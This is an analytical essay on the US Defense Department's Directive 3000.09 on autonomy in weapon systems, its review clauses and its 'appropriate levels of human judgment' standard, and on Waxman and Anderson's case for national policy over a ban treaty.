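# Matthew Waxman on US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons

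## What did the 2012 directive require?

Directive 3000.09 is the US Defense Department's policy on weapons that can choose and attack targets on their own. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the first version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which took effect on 21 November of that year. It was the first policy on such weapons that any country had announced, according to *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), a critique by the campaigning organization Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC). The directive is an internal order that binds the armed services, the combatant commands and the department's own agencies, but not the rest of the government. It did not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which was active in drone strikes at the time.

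The law professors Matthew Waxman and Kenneth Anderson cited the directive as one instrument of the approach they favored, regulation through national policy instead of a ban treaty. Waxman came to Columbia Law School in 2008 after senior posts at the State Department, the National Security Council and the Defense Department, according to Columbia Law School's *Matthew C. Waxman*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Matthew C. Waxman* lists his Defense Department post as deputy assistant secretary for detainee affairs. Anderson, a professor at American University's Washington College of Law, calls Waxman his "frequent co-author" on autonomous weapons (Anderson 2017).

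### The law the directive builds on

Distinction and proportionality, two rules of the law of war, come up constantly in arguments about these weapons. Both appear in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Distinction (Article 48) requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Proportionality (Article 51) forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. An attack that incidentally kills civilians can therefore be lawful, depending on what harm and advantage the attacker could expect beforehand.

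Article 36 adds a duty that applies before any fighting. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains this review in a 2006 guide, which appears in its casebook as *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*. The reviewer first looks for a specific prohibition, such as the bans on poison and on blinding lasers. If none applies, the reviewer tests the weapon, in its normal or expected use, against the general rules, including distinction and proportionality. The reviewer need not foresee every possible misuse. Because commanders mostly apply the general rules case by case in the field, a review can establish only whether the weapon can be used lawfully in foreseeable situations. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon with a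 very wide destructive radius, which a commander might find hard to use lawfully against a target among civilians. The reviewer should attach conditions to the approval of such a weapon, and the armed forces should include them in their rules of engagement.

The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Defense Department policy requires legal review of weapons. The department's instruction on the subject dates from October 1974, three years before the protocol. Replying to a questionnaire from a Stockholm research institute, the Defense Department (2017) said that an authorized attorney must review each weapon it intends to acquire, and that the Army, Navy and Air Force each run their own review procedure. Department policy does not specifically require review of new methods of warfare, which Article 36 covers. Directive 3000.09 kept the existing legal review and added requirements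 on design, testing and high-level approval.

### Purpose and definitions

The directive's narrow stated aim is to minimize the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The glossary defines an unintended engagement as a use of force that damages people or objects the human operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. It also defines failure broadly, to include coding errors, operators' mistakes, jamming, decoys, cyber attacks, enemy infiltration of the supply chain, and unanticipated battlefield situations. The directive does not address whether a machine should kill the people its users intend to kill.

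The directive did not signal a retreat from the technology either. When it came out, the Federation of American Scientists noted that the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the department, had urged the department the summer before to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions".

The review procedure depends on the directive's definitions. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. This class includes human-supervised autonomous weapons, which are designed so that an operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. The 2012 wording for autonomous weapons became widely used in international debate, according to *Exploring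 the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*.

In the directive, a target is "selected" when someone has determined that this particular target, or group of targets, is to be engaged. A weapon is semi-autonomous as long as a person makes that decision, even if the machine finds, tracks and identifies possible targets, points them out to the operator, ranks the ones the operator has chosen, times the shot and steers the final approach. The glossary even includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. Such a missile homes in on what its seeker finds when it switches on, and it counts as semi-autonomous if the operators' tactics and procedures maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in view at that moment. A weapon's class therefore depends partly on how people use it. If the same missile were fired into an area where its users did not know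 what it would find, it would look much more like an autonomous weapon.

Human Rights Watch and its Harvard partner used different terms, which recur in the literature. Their "human-in-the-loop" weapon corresponds to the directive's semi-autonomous system, and their "human-on-the-loop" weapon to the human-supervised one. A "human-out-of-the-loop" weapon selects and attacks targets with no human input. The directive's term "autonomous" covers both on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop weapons.

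### Judgment, testing and training

The directive's central standard requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As written, the standard governs design and does not require a person to approve each shot. The glossary does not define "appropriate levels", and its practical meaning has been in dispute ever since.

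The duties around it are more concrete. The armed services must put hardware and software through rigorous verification and realistic testing, so that the weapons:

- work as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt;
- complete an engagement within the time the commander and operator intended, and otherwise break it off or ask a human for further input;
- resist failures that could cause unintended engagements or let unauthorized parties take control.

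After any change to a weapon that has passed its first operational trials, testers must check that critical safety features still work and test each new operating state the change has created. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, see what state the system is in, and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must certify that their operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment, and must review doctrine and training periodically. Those who authorize, direct or operate the weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, so human duties under that law are unchanged.

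Human Rights Watch and IHRC doubted that the testing rules could deliver what they seemed to offer. Realistic conditions are hard to recreate, and testers cannot fully predict how an adaptive enemy will behave. They argued that it would be very difficult to prove in advance that a weapon would protect civilians in all circumstances. The point is fair, but the directive requires much less than proof. Testers have to meet a standard "consistent with the potential consequences" of a failure, which is a matter of managing risk.

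The directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems for cyberspace operations, mines, unexploded ordnance, unarmed drones, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator steers by hand, such as by wire or laser. It gives no reasons for these exclusions. The exclusion of mines is odd, since a mine goes off without any further human decision.

### The senior review

For the weapons it does cover, the directive sorts by intended use. Three categories need no special approval and pass through the department's ordinary acquisition procedures, legal review included:

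- **Clause 4.c.(1):** semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not. If the weapon sits on an unmanned platform, it must not start selecting targets for itself when communications fail.
- **Clause 4.c.(2):** human-supervised autonomous weapons for local defense against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number (in the directive's terms, "time-critical or saturation attacks"). They may defend manned installations from fixed positions, or manned platforms from on board, and they may not select humans as targets.
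- **Clause 4.c.(3):** autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack, against equipment.

Any other use goes to senior review under clause 4.d. Three officials must each approve it twice: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking military officer.

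The first approval comes before formal development. The officials must ensure that the design allows for appropriate levels of human judgment and includes safeguards against failure and tampering. They must also ensure that the weapon will end an engagement or seek human input if the engagement overruns the intended time, that plans for realistic testing exist, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

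The second approval comes before fielding. By then, the system, training and doctrine must have been shown to allow operators to exercise judgment and comply with the law of war. Tests must have assessed performance under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do, and the full legal review must be complete.

In cases of "urgent military operational need", the three officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-ranking official, to waive these requirements, except for the legal review. The directive does not define the phrase, and Human Rights Watch and IHRC called the provision a loophole within a loophole. Still, identifiable officials must request and approve any waiver.

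If modifying an exempt weapon or using it in a new way would take it outside its category, commanders in the field must first get approval under clause 4.d.

### Three weapons under the rules

The first example is a ship's anti-missile gun, such as the US Navy's Phalanx. Once the crew has switched it on, the gun detects incoming missiles and fires at them without waiting for an order, so it is an autonomous weapon system. It is also human-supervised, because the crew watches it and can stop it. Clause 4.c.(2) exempts the gun from senior review because it targets missiles and defends a manned ship, from on board, against attacks that leave seconds for a decision. The same gun on a ship with nobody aboard would need senior review, because the exemption covers only the defense of manned platforms and installations.

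The second weapon is a missile that a pilot fires at a vehicle she has chosen. The missile guides itself to the vehicle, perhaps with no further contact with the aircraft. Because a person selected the target, the missile is semi-autonomous under clause 4.c.(1), so it too needs no senior review. This is true even if the missile will kill everyone in the vehicle, because lethality does not trigger the review for semi-autonomous weapons.

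The third is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive on. Suppose its software selects and attacks human targets without an operator's approval. Clause 4.c.(1) does not apply because no operator has selected the target. Clause 4.c.(2) does not apply either, even if an operator monitors the munition and can abort the attack, because the munition selects humans and is not defending an installation or a manned platform. Clause 4.c.(3) covers only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The munition therefore falls under clause 4.d, which requires senior review before formal development and again before fielding. If an operator instead used the video feed to choose the person to attack before each dive, the munition would be semi-autonomous and would not need this review.

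If the three officials approve the loitering munition both times, the services may field it. The directive bans no weapon. It lists uses that go through ordinary channels and sets a procedure for everything else. How restrictive this procedure is depends on how often senior officials refuse approval, and the directive does not require them to refuse anything that meets its criteria. Human Rights Watch and IHRC described the directive as "in effect a moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons and clause 4.d as a waiver from a general prohibition on lethal use, but the text contains no general prohibition to waive.

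The two groups were on firmer ground about its permanence. The 2012 text required the department to reissue, cancel or recertify the directive within five years, failing which it would expire on 21 November 2022. (An amended Defense Department text of May 2017, whose changes the department described as administrative, no longer has the expiry date.)

### Two days after "Losing Humanity"

Human Rights Watch had published *Losing Humanity* (2012), a 50-page report written with the Harvard clinic, on 19 November, two days before the directive. The report called on all states to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, both through a legally binding international instrument and through national laws. It argued that machines could not apply distinction and proportionality, since both require human judgment, and that no one could fairly be held responsible for what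 the machines did. In the accompanying release, Human Rights Watch (2012), Steve Goose, the director of the organization's arms division, said action was urgent because the more countries invested in the technology, the harder it would be to persuade them to give it up. Anderson had become head of that division in 1991, according to the Carnegie Council's *Kenneth Anderson*.

The timing was probably a coincidence, since two days is too short for the Pentagon to have drafted fifteen pages of policy in reply, but it meant that the directive arrived in the middle of an argument. On 27 November, Wittes (2012), the editor of the national security site Lawfare, posted the directive's main provisions in *Pentagon Directive on "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"* and introduced them as a contribution to a subject that Waxman, Anderson and Human Rights Watch had all just been discussing.

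## Why did Waxman and Anderson favor national policy, and where did the directive fit?

Waxman and Anderson proposed something very similar to the directive before it existed. The working draft of their *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012) is dated 5 April 2012, seven months before Ashton Carter signed Directive 3000.09. Its footnotes cite articles from 16 and 19 April, so they kept revising it for at least two weeks. The final version appeared that December in the journal *Policy Review*.

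The draft already set out the national-policy approach, in which each state publishes its own standards and reviews for autonomous weapons and shared international norms grow out of them. Waxman and Anderson used "norms" to mean widely held expectations about proper conduct, not binding law. They wanted the United States to work out "internal state norms and best practices", apply them to its own weapons and then bring them into talks with other governments. Lawyers would start reviewing a weapon during research. Officials would be open about how they vet weapons, share test results with allies, and might later build export standards on the same rules. To announce policy, Waxman and Anderson suggested "perhaps directives by the Secretary of Defense", followed by periodic statements of the legal reasons behind particular decisions. They cited the US policies on landmines and cluster munitions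 as precedents, but conceded in a footnote that in both cases the United States had been reacting to campaigners and others abroad.

When the directive appeared, the journalist Spencer Ackerman wrote in *Wired* that Waxman and Anderson should be pleased with it. Anderson replied on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy that they were, and that he expected the Pentagon's approach to prevail because he saw no serious competitor. He did not claim that their draft had influenced the directive.

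### The case against a treaty

In April 2013, the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, published the fullest version of Anderson and Waxman's argument, *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Anderson announced it in a post of the same title on the blog Opinio Juris. He explained that their earlier paper had dealt mostly with policy and process because Human Rights Watch had not yet begun its campaign. The new essay argued directly against a ban.

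Anderson and Waxman's argument for national policy starts from the premise that automation arrives in small steps. A small armed robot that scouts ahead of infantry in a town might at first look for signs of enemy weapons and alert a soldier, who decides whether to fire. A later model might fire unless the soldier vetoes the shot, and a still later one might fire by itself and request permission only when the estimated civilian harm exceeds some level. Because an enemy can jam the radio link, designers also have a reason to make the robot work without one. Anderson and Waxman argue that governments will never agree on which of these steps a treaty should forbid. In the 2012 draft they contrasted this with chemical and biological weapons, where everyone knows what the forbidden end product is and the treaties can concentrate on the ingredients.

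This is a good argument against a ban that depends on one definition, but a weaker one against a treaty that restricts use, such as one that allows autonomous weapons only against other machines at sea. Anderson and Waxman had a different objection to treaties of that kind. They argued that any rules specific enough to guide designers would soon be out of date, while more lasting rules would be too vague to guide them.

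They also expected a treaty to have little effect on the states most likely to develop and use the weapons. They imagined a weapon, built in China, Russia or somewhere else, that shoots at whatever is shooting and has no means of taking account of civilians. Such a weapon is much easier to build than a lawful one. But a policy made in Washington does not bind the foreign manufacturer either. They answered that shared norms make it politically and diplomatically harder to produce, sell or use unlawful weapons. A treaty does this too, and they themselves credited the ban on poison gas with "very considerable effectiveness" over the twentieth century. The real difference is that a ban would require law-abiding states to give up the weapons, which Anderson, Reisner and Waxman pointed out in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014) could hand a clear advantage to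 states that refused to join or cheated.

A ban might also lead to more civilian deaths. Soldiers make mistakes out of fear, panic and vengeance, and a machine might identify targets more accurately or use less force. If states banned development as well as use, nobody would find out whether machines could do this. The 2014 paper gives the example of Libya in 2011, where NATO's manned aircraft were reportedly too slow to hit vehicles moving among civilians in towns and could not stay overhead long enough. The alliance asked the United States for drones. This shows the value of speed and endurance, but people piloted those drones remotely, so the episode is not evidence that machines choose targets better than people. Anderson and Waxman presented the humanitarian gain only as a possibility.

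The last part of the argument, about timing, is the only one that leads to specific demands on national policy. By the time a finished weapon reaches the lawyers, engineers have settled its hardware and software and the government has spent the money. A review at that stage can easily end up justifying the weapon, so legal scrutiny has to begin at the research stage. International expectations also become fixed early. If the United States keeps quiet about its standards, campaigners who want a ban and governments that want hardly any limits will shape those expectations. Waxman and Anderson therefore rejected waiting to see how the technology developed, and they urged officials to resist their instinct for secrecy.

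### The reply to "Losing Humanity"

Anderson and Waxman first answered Human Rights Watch on 26 November 2012, a week after its report, in *Human Rights Watch Report on Killer Robots, and Our Critique*. Anderson later wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy that the critique challenged the report's factual premises, especially its confidence about the long-run future of technology and about human empathy as a restraint on killing. Tom Malinowski replied for Human Rights Watch on Lawfare, where he hoped that neither professor was "a cyborg sent from the future". In the exchange, Anderson and Waxman wrote that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, hardly needed sophisticated robots to wipe out civilians, and that only a combination of power and principles would stop him.

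The Hoover essay deals with four objections to autonomy in weapons. One is that no machine will ever be able to apply distinction and proportionality. Anderson and Waxman considered this a prediction about technology that nobody had a sound basis for making. They conceded that the critics might be right, but added that a weapon can be lawful without weighing military gain against civilian harm. Its designers could program it not to fire if it detects any person within a set distance of the target. Such a rule is stricter than the law and far easier to write into software.

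A second objection is that a machine should never make the decision to kill, however well it performs. Waxman and Anderson admitted that one either accepts this principle or does not, and they did not accept it. In their view, any weapon that selects and attacks targets must be able to meet the requirements of the law of war, and whether a human or a machine does the selecting is morally secondary. In their later handbook chapter, *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* (2017), they conceded that a machine's decision to kill may diminish the dignity of the person killed, but argued that this concern must at some point be outweighed if the machine kills fewer people.

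Critics also ask whom a court could punish for a machine's war crime. Anderson and Waxman replied that prosecuting individuals is only one way to enforce the law of war, and that the law works mostly by holding a whole side responsible, through its planning, rules of engagement and weapons reviews. Another objection is that safer and more precise weapons make war too easy to start. They answered that withholding such weapons would make hostages of soldiers and civilians, exposing them to danger to put pressure on politicians.

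The reply is convincing against the claim that machines can *never* comply, but it gives less support to Waxman and Anderson's own position, which also depends on unknown technology. They wanted supporters of a ban to "bear responsibility" for the benefits a ban might prevent. By the same standard, supporters of gradual regulation would have to answer for the harm that weapons do while the norms are still forming.

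### What the essay takes from the directive

The Hoover essay is about 12,000 words long, and the directive appears in only five short passages and an endnote on testing. On the first page, Waxman and Anderson borrow its definition of an autonomous weapon system. They later admit that applying this definition "will probably encounter trouble in many particular cases", mostly over whether the operator's role is robust enough for the system to count as less than autonomous. They credit the directive's drafters with understanding this problem.

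In discussing accountability, Anderson and Waxman called the directive "innovative" for requiring soldiers to learn how to operate the systems properly and how to decide whether an automated or autonomous system suits a particular battlefield. A commander who has had this training but still sends the wrong weapon into a crowded town is easier to blame than one who never learned the weapon's limits. They claimed only that such provisions "point to practical ways" of strengthening accountability.

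Waxman and Anderson also use the directive as an example of how to declare policy. In 2012 they suggested "directives by the Secretary of Defense." Their 2013 essay repeats that sentence and adds in parentheses that the Deputy Secretary had already issued one. Here the directive illustrates a case they had made without it a year earlier.

Waxman and Anderson gave the directive a larger place in the 2017 chapter, which opens with it and "Losing Humanity" as the two documents that started the public debate. They wrote that the two positions had a "ships passing in the night" quality because the Defense Department was dealing with current engineering and Human Rights Watch with predictions about the long run. They also noted that the directive rests on the assumption that more automation, in some circumstances even full autonomy, is a legitimate aim of weapons design. An opponent had read it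 the same way within a week of its release. Gubrud (2012) wrote in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, for a group that wanted a ban, that the directive was based on a presumption that the United States would go on to develop and use such weapons.

### National policy first, a treaty later

The authors' opposition to treaties softened. In 2013 they called ambitions for a treaty "regulating or prohibiting" these weapons misguided. A year later, writing with Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law department, they accepted that the world would probably need some international instrument eventually. The 2014 paper proposes regulation in three tiers that would advance together:

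- **International:** an instrument, neither a ban nor a moratorium, confirming that the existing law of war and its weapons reviews apply. It could also tell commanders what they must know before using an autonomous weapon, or require every such weapon to have a means of human override.
- **National:** rules made by each state, above all by those already developing the weapons. Many details would stay secret, but states would publish their general policies and share good practice.
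- **Industry and armed forces:** guidance for companies on what they should and should not build, and operating procedures for the troops.

Directive 3000.09 belongs to the national tier, and Anderson and colleagues called it "a step in this direction". They pointed to the *Tallinn Manual*, in which legal experts interpreted existing law for cyber warfare, as a possible model for the international tier. Anderson and colleagues wanted states to be more directly involved, however. They argued that states would comply with an international text only if it largely codified practices they had already adopted.

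States held expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014 and 2015 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which members can add protocols on particular weapons. By 2017, Anderson and Waxman thought good regulation might well require a new protocol, but only after "an extended period of gestation at the national level". They thought informal talks would let governments explore legal views without the pressure of a negotiation, while early treaty drafting would produce generalities, which the law of war already has. They called their method slow and "unapologetically state-centric". Their later dispute with supporters of a treaty was therefore partly about whether national policy should come first. It was also about what a treaty should say, because the protocol they had in mind would not prohibit autonomous weapons as such.

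### What they asked for and what the directive supplied

The 2012 draft makes a fair yardstick, since the authors wrote it before they could have fitted their demands to the directive.

| What Anderson and Waxman asked for | What the 2012 directive supplied |
|---|---|
| Legal review from the research stage | A preliminary legal review before formal development and a full one before fielding, for weapons that need senior review. Earlier research needs no such approval. |
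| Public standards | Published definitions, testing duties and approval criteria. The central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no definition. |
| Periodic statements of the legal reasons for decisions | No such duty |
| Openness about vetting, including standards and metrics | A public account of who approves what, and on which criteria. No published metrics, and no duty to report how reviews turn out. |
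| Test results shared with allies | No such duty |
| Export standards, and later a common export regime | No new standards. Foreign sales stay under existing security and disclosure procedures. |

The directive fits Waxman and Anderson's approach best on domestic procedure. Even there, Anderson slightly overstated the process's reach when he wrote on Opinio Juris that it went back to "the very beginning" of research and development, because a research program may have settled a good deal before the first senior approval. But the directive's detailed duties on operator training went beyond anything in the 2012 draft. Anderson also saw the difficulty with the central standard, writing on The Volokh Conspiracy in December 2012 that the word "appropriate" could make the directive admirably adaptable, or could be "a weasel-word that can mean anything to anybody".

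The directive omits most of the outward-looking items. That is unsurprising in an internal order to the armed services, and the government could have pursued diplomacy by other means. The omission still matters to Waxman and Anderson's argument because they expected national policy to grow into international norms through the exchange of experience. As they wrote in the 2017 chapter, "Shared norms require at least some shared information." Another government could copy the directive's text but could not learn from it how American officials applied the criteria to an actual weapon, or whether they had ever turned one down.

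### Does the blurred line count against the directive too?

If gradual automation makes it impossible to agree on which weapons a treaty forbids, it should also make it hard to decide which weapons need senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need that review, and Anderson and Waxman expected trouble at the boundary between them and autonomous ones. The problem is worse because, according to the 2014 paper, highly automated and fully autonomous systems have basically the same architecture, so engineers who can build a system with a human override can probably reprogram it to work without one.

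Suppose a loitering munition shows its operator a video image and waits for approval before it dives, and a software update then removes the wait. A foreign inspector would see the same aircraft, warhead and perhaps control screen. Anderson and colleagues concluded that a ban would be easy to circumvent and hard to enforce. But the Pentagon would also have to notice the update before it could apply the directive's rule on modified weapons.

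Part of Waxman and Anderson's reply is good. The 2014 paper describes the two kinds of system as virtually indistinguishable to an observer who does not know "a lot about how that system is used". The Defense Department's own reviewers can learn this by reading the software, watching the training and questioning the crews, which no government is likely to let a foreign inspector do. They can therefore judge autonomy case by case, as the 2017 chapter recommends, by examining what the machine does, what the operator does and how the two interact.

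Misclassifying a weapon also has less serious consequences under the directive than under a ban. If officials wrongly class a weapon as semi-autonomous, it does not need the three senior approvals, but it still has to pass legal review and testing and meet the standard of human judgment. Under a ban, the same mistake would determine whether the weapon was legal. In his first post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Anderson made the related point that the reviews Human Rights Watch wanted seemed designed to detect when a ban had taken effect, whereas the Pentagon's were meant to check at each stage that people kept an appropriate role.

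The other part of the reply is that the department can rewrite a definition that works badly without asking other governments. It revised the whole directive in 2023, although Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the new text did not radically change the policy. But the department could also loosen a definition on its own authority. Treaties can be flexible too. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has built-in periodic review meetings, as the 2017 chapter mentions, although changing a treaty takes the agreement of many states.

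The reply therefore succeeds against a ban that outsiders would have to verify, but it does not show that the directive's own boundary is safe. The reviewers with the access to judge a borderline weapon work for the department that wants to use it, and a program office that wants to avoid senior review has a reason to overstate the operator's role. Gradual automation is a good reason to examine each weapon closely and repeatedly, but it does not justify leaving the examination entirely to the department that owns it. The directive mostly left out the openness that Anderson and Waxman asked for, which would have let others check the results.

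## Does "appropriate levels of human judgment" restrain anyone?

The Defense Department discloses so little about how it treats particular weapons that critics and defenders of Directive 3000.09 have argued mostly about the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." This standard governs design, so a weapon can meet it even if the person who fires it gives the decision little thought. A commander can also exercise that judgment hours before a weapon selects its target. The directive does not define "appropriate," so it sets no minimum.

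### How the US government reads it

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is deliberately vague. The US mission to the United Nations said in a 2016 statement that the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the phrase became a centerpiece of the US position in the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

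The United States gave those talks a longer explanation in August 2018, in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*. It argued that the appropriate level of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon, and that less human involvement is sometimes better. For example, the Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot defenses hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. The United States expected such cases to become more common as the technology improved.

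The same paper separates judgment from control. An operator might control every aspect of a weapon and yet approve the machine's recommended strikes by reflex, in which case the operator exercises "little, if any, judgment". A person can also give up control and get what he wants. The Air Force has a system that takes over an aircraft about to fly into the ground and hands it back once the danger has passed. (Nobody is choosing a target in that example, so it supports only the general point.)

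A person can decide in advance what an autonomous weapon may attack, so the weapon does not have to make legal assessments itself. A commander could, for example, confine it to an enemy headquarters complex or set its sensors to look for radar signals that civilian objects do not generally emit.

Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for the 2023 edition, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that appropriate judgment means an informed human decision before the use of force, by someone accountable for it. The directive does not contain the words "human in the loop", and Horowitz says the drafters left them out on purpose. He imagines an air-to-air missile for use where the enemy has jammed communications. A commander authorizes force and a pilot launches the missile, which then searches for a target with image-recognition software and which nobody can call back.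 In his view, the commander and the pilot have exercised the necessary judgment.

Horowitz expects an autonomous tank to need much more human oversight and a narrower mission, because it would meet so many kinds of targets and circumstances. A fixed rule requiring a person to approve every shot would disable the Phalanx when a ship most needs it, while one requiring only a decision at launch would be far too loose for a tank in a town. This is the best argument for a flexible term, but it shows only that the required level of judgment must vary, and the department could still publish different minimums for different kinds of weapons.

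### Meaningful human control

Many campaigners and some states prefer "meaningful human control". Forty-two states endorsed it in a joint statement to the UN talks in September 2025, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site. The term has no agreed definition either, but its supporters generally want people to keep control over target selection and the attack itself. Horowitz's missile would probably fail a strict version of this test, since nobody can overrule it after launch.

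The United States objected in 2018 that "control" means different things to different delegations, and that the way people control one weapon may have little relevance to another. It also argued that the law of war protects civilians through distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack, so control is only a means to those ends. In its view, guided weapons have increased states' control over force. The radar-hunting HARM missile, for instance, detects and steers itself toward a category of target that people have programmed into it. Horowitz adds that meaningful human control implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons receive, let alone unguided ones.

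Horowitz's point is a good argument against any demand for continuous supervision. It is weaker against a milder demand that people limit the targets, area and duration of an attack, because the American examples of the headquarters and the radar signals already include some of these limits. The complaint about divergent interpretations applies equally to "appropriate".

Campaigners found the American alternative too loose. In a statement to the same session, ICRAC (2018), the International Committee for Robot Arms Control welcomed a move by states away from "broad, brush-stroke terms", including "appropriate human judgement". Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the talks, objected that the United States was assuming its weapons would do what a commander wants even without human control over targeting. The United States pointed in response to engineering, testing and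 training, which can make a weapon more predictable, but a commander still cannot know everything it will encounter.

The two vocabularies can be combined. British defense policy requires "appropriate human oversight", and The Cove quotes a wider British document that refers to meaningful human control achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". The choice of adjective therefore matters less than whether anyone specifies the time, information and authority that the human must have.

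### What Waxman and Anderson made of the standard

Waxman and Anderson's 2013 Hoover essay never quotes the phrase, but Anderson had discussed it in his first post on The Volokh Conspiracy in November 2012, where he also spoke for Waxman. He explained that the directive used a general standard "without specifying in each case what that will mean" because it had to cover all military systems. He approved of this, since reviewers could apply the standard to a real design instead of guessing at future technology. A few weeks later, he admitted that "appropriate" might turn out to be a weasel word.

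In his post, Anderson writes of appropriate levels of human *control*, although the directive's term is *judgment*. Anderson and Waxman quote the directive correctly near the beginning of their 2017 chapter, but at the end they describe meaningful human control as a concept found in the directive. A year later, the US government was insisting that control and judgment were distinct.

They object to "meaningful human control" partly because the term is ambiguous. They predicted that the United States would accept it and announce that its own weapons complied, that campaigners would take it to rule out every truly autonomous weapon, and that other advanced militaries would urge everyone to adopt it while secretly developing such weapons. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" is open to much the same objection. Their position is still defensible, because rival governments that sign a vague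 treaty have no superior to settle what it means, whereas the Defense Department has a chain of command. That chain of command can decide whether a particular weapon meets the standard, but outsiders do not learn what it decides.

Since Waxman and Anderson considered it morally secondary whether a human or a machine selects the target, they also wanted rules to stay "neutral as between human or machine". This is hard to reconcile with the directive, which requires some human judgment for every weapon it covers. The two positions are compatible only if the appropriate level can fall very low when a machine performs better, which the 2018 American paper comes close to accepting. For Waxman and Anderson, then, the real restraint has to come from the law of war and from testing. They thought the hard part was turning legal rules into engineering requirements that are "testable, quantifiable,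 measurable, and reasonable", a phrase they took from two specialists in weapons reviews, and "appropriate levels" is not yet such a requirement.

### The operator who cannot intervene

Anderson and Waxman made their most useful observation about human judgment in 2013, though without using the directive's phrase. They warned of a "mistaken belief" that an operator can meaningfully supervise a weapon in real time. The operator may have too little time or training, or no source of information apart from the machine. A system that its users believe to be only partly automated might then "turn out to be effectively autonomous". Their 2017 chapter describes such an operator as technically still on the loop but functionally out of it.

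Suppose one operator supervises several loitering munitions. When a munition finds a target, it sends an image and dives 30 seconds later unless the operator vetoes the attack. A proper check takes 20 seconds, so with one munition in the air, the operator has time for a real decision. If six find targets at the same moment, the operator has time to check only one, and the other five dive without review even though the veto button still works.

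These munitions count as autonomous. If the operator had to approve each dive, they would count as semi-autonomous and would not need senior review. Yet an operator who approves all six dives within 30 seconds has only nominally chosen most of the targets. In 2018, the United States itself described such reflexive button-pressing as hardly judgment at all.

For the standard to have any effect, reviewers therefore have to examine the operator's workload, information and training as well as the controls. They can do so because the standard also applies to semi-autonomous weapons. But the directive sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of weapons per operator. In their 2013 review, Human Rights Watch and IHRC asked whether one person managing a dozen supervised weapons could meet the standard. They acknowledged that defining the right level was difficult at that stage, but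 considered it essential if the department pursued more autonomy. The United States would reply that the answer depends on the weapon and the setting. That is true in the example, where one operator may be enough for a dozen munitions that report an hour apart. But someone still has to work out the safe number for each weapon, and outsiders cannot tell whether the department has done so.

*CCW/GGE.1/2019/WP.7* (2019), a working paper for the UN talks, explains that a supervisor needs time and a physical means to intervene, but may still fail to exercise judgment because people tend to trust a machine's suggestions, lose track of the situation or feel less responsible for what the machine does. The Cove describes a disputed case from Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that the military relied heavily on target lists generated with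 AI. Officers reportedly approved recommendations from one system, Lavender, after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military called the magazine's figures baseless and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Lavender recommends targets and does not fire at them, but the case shows that a person's approval of a strike is little evidence of how much judgment they exercised.

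### Responsibility and speed

Gubrud, writing for ICRAC six days after the directive appeared, saw the phrase as a legal defense for the department. If a weapon allows for human judgment, the people who authorize and operate it would bear the duty to comply with the law of war. The argument that no computer can apply distinction and proportionality therefore doesn't rebut the department's position, because the department never said that a computer would. Gubrud added that officials could deny having approved any lethal, fully autonomous weapon and cite the policy to deflect questions.

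The United States defends the same way of assigning responsibility. Machines are not moral agents, so people remain answerable for the force they use, however sophisticated the weapon. This is surely better than blaming the software, but it is fair to commanders only if they could foresee roughly what the weapon would do. If senior officials approved the weapon and trainers certified the crew, a commander who followed every instruction and still killed civilians could reasonably blame their superiors.

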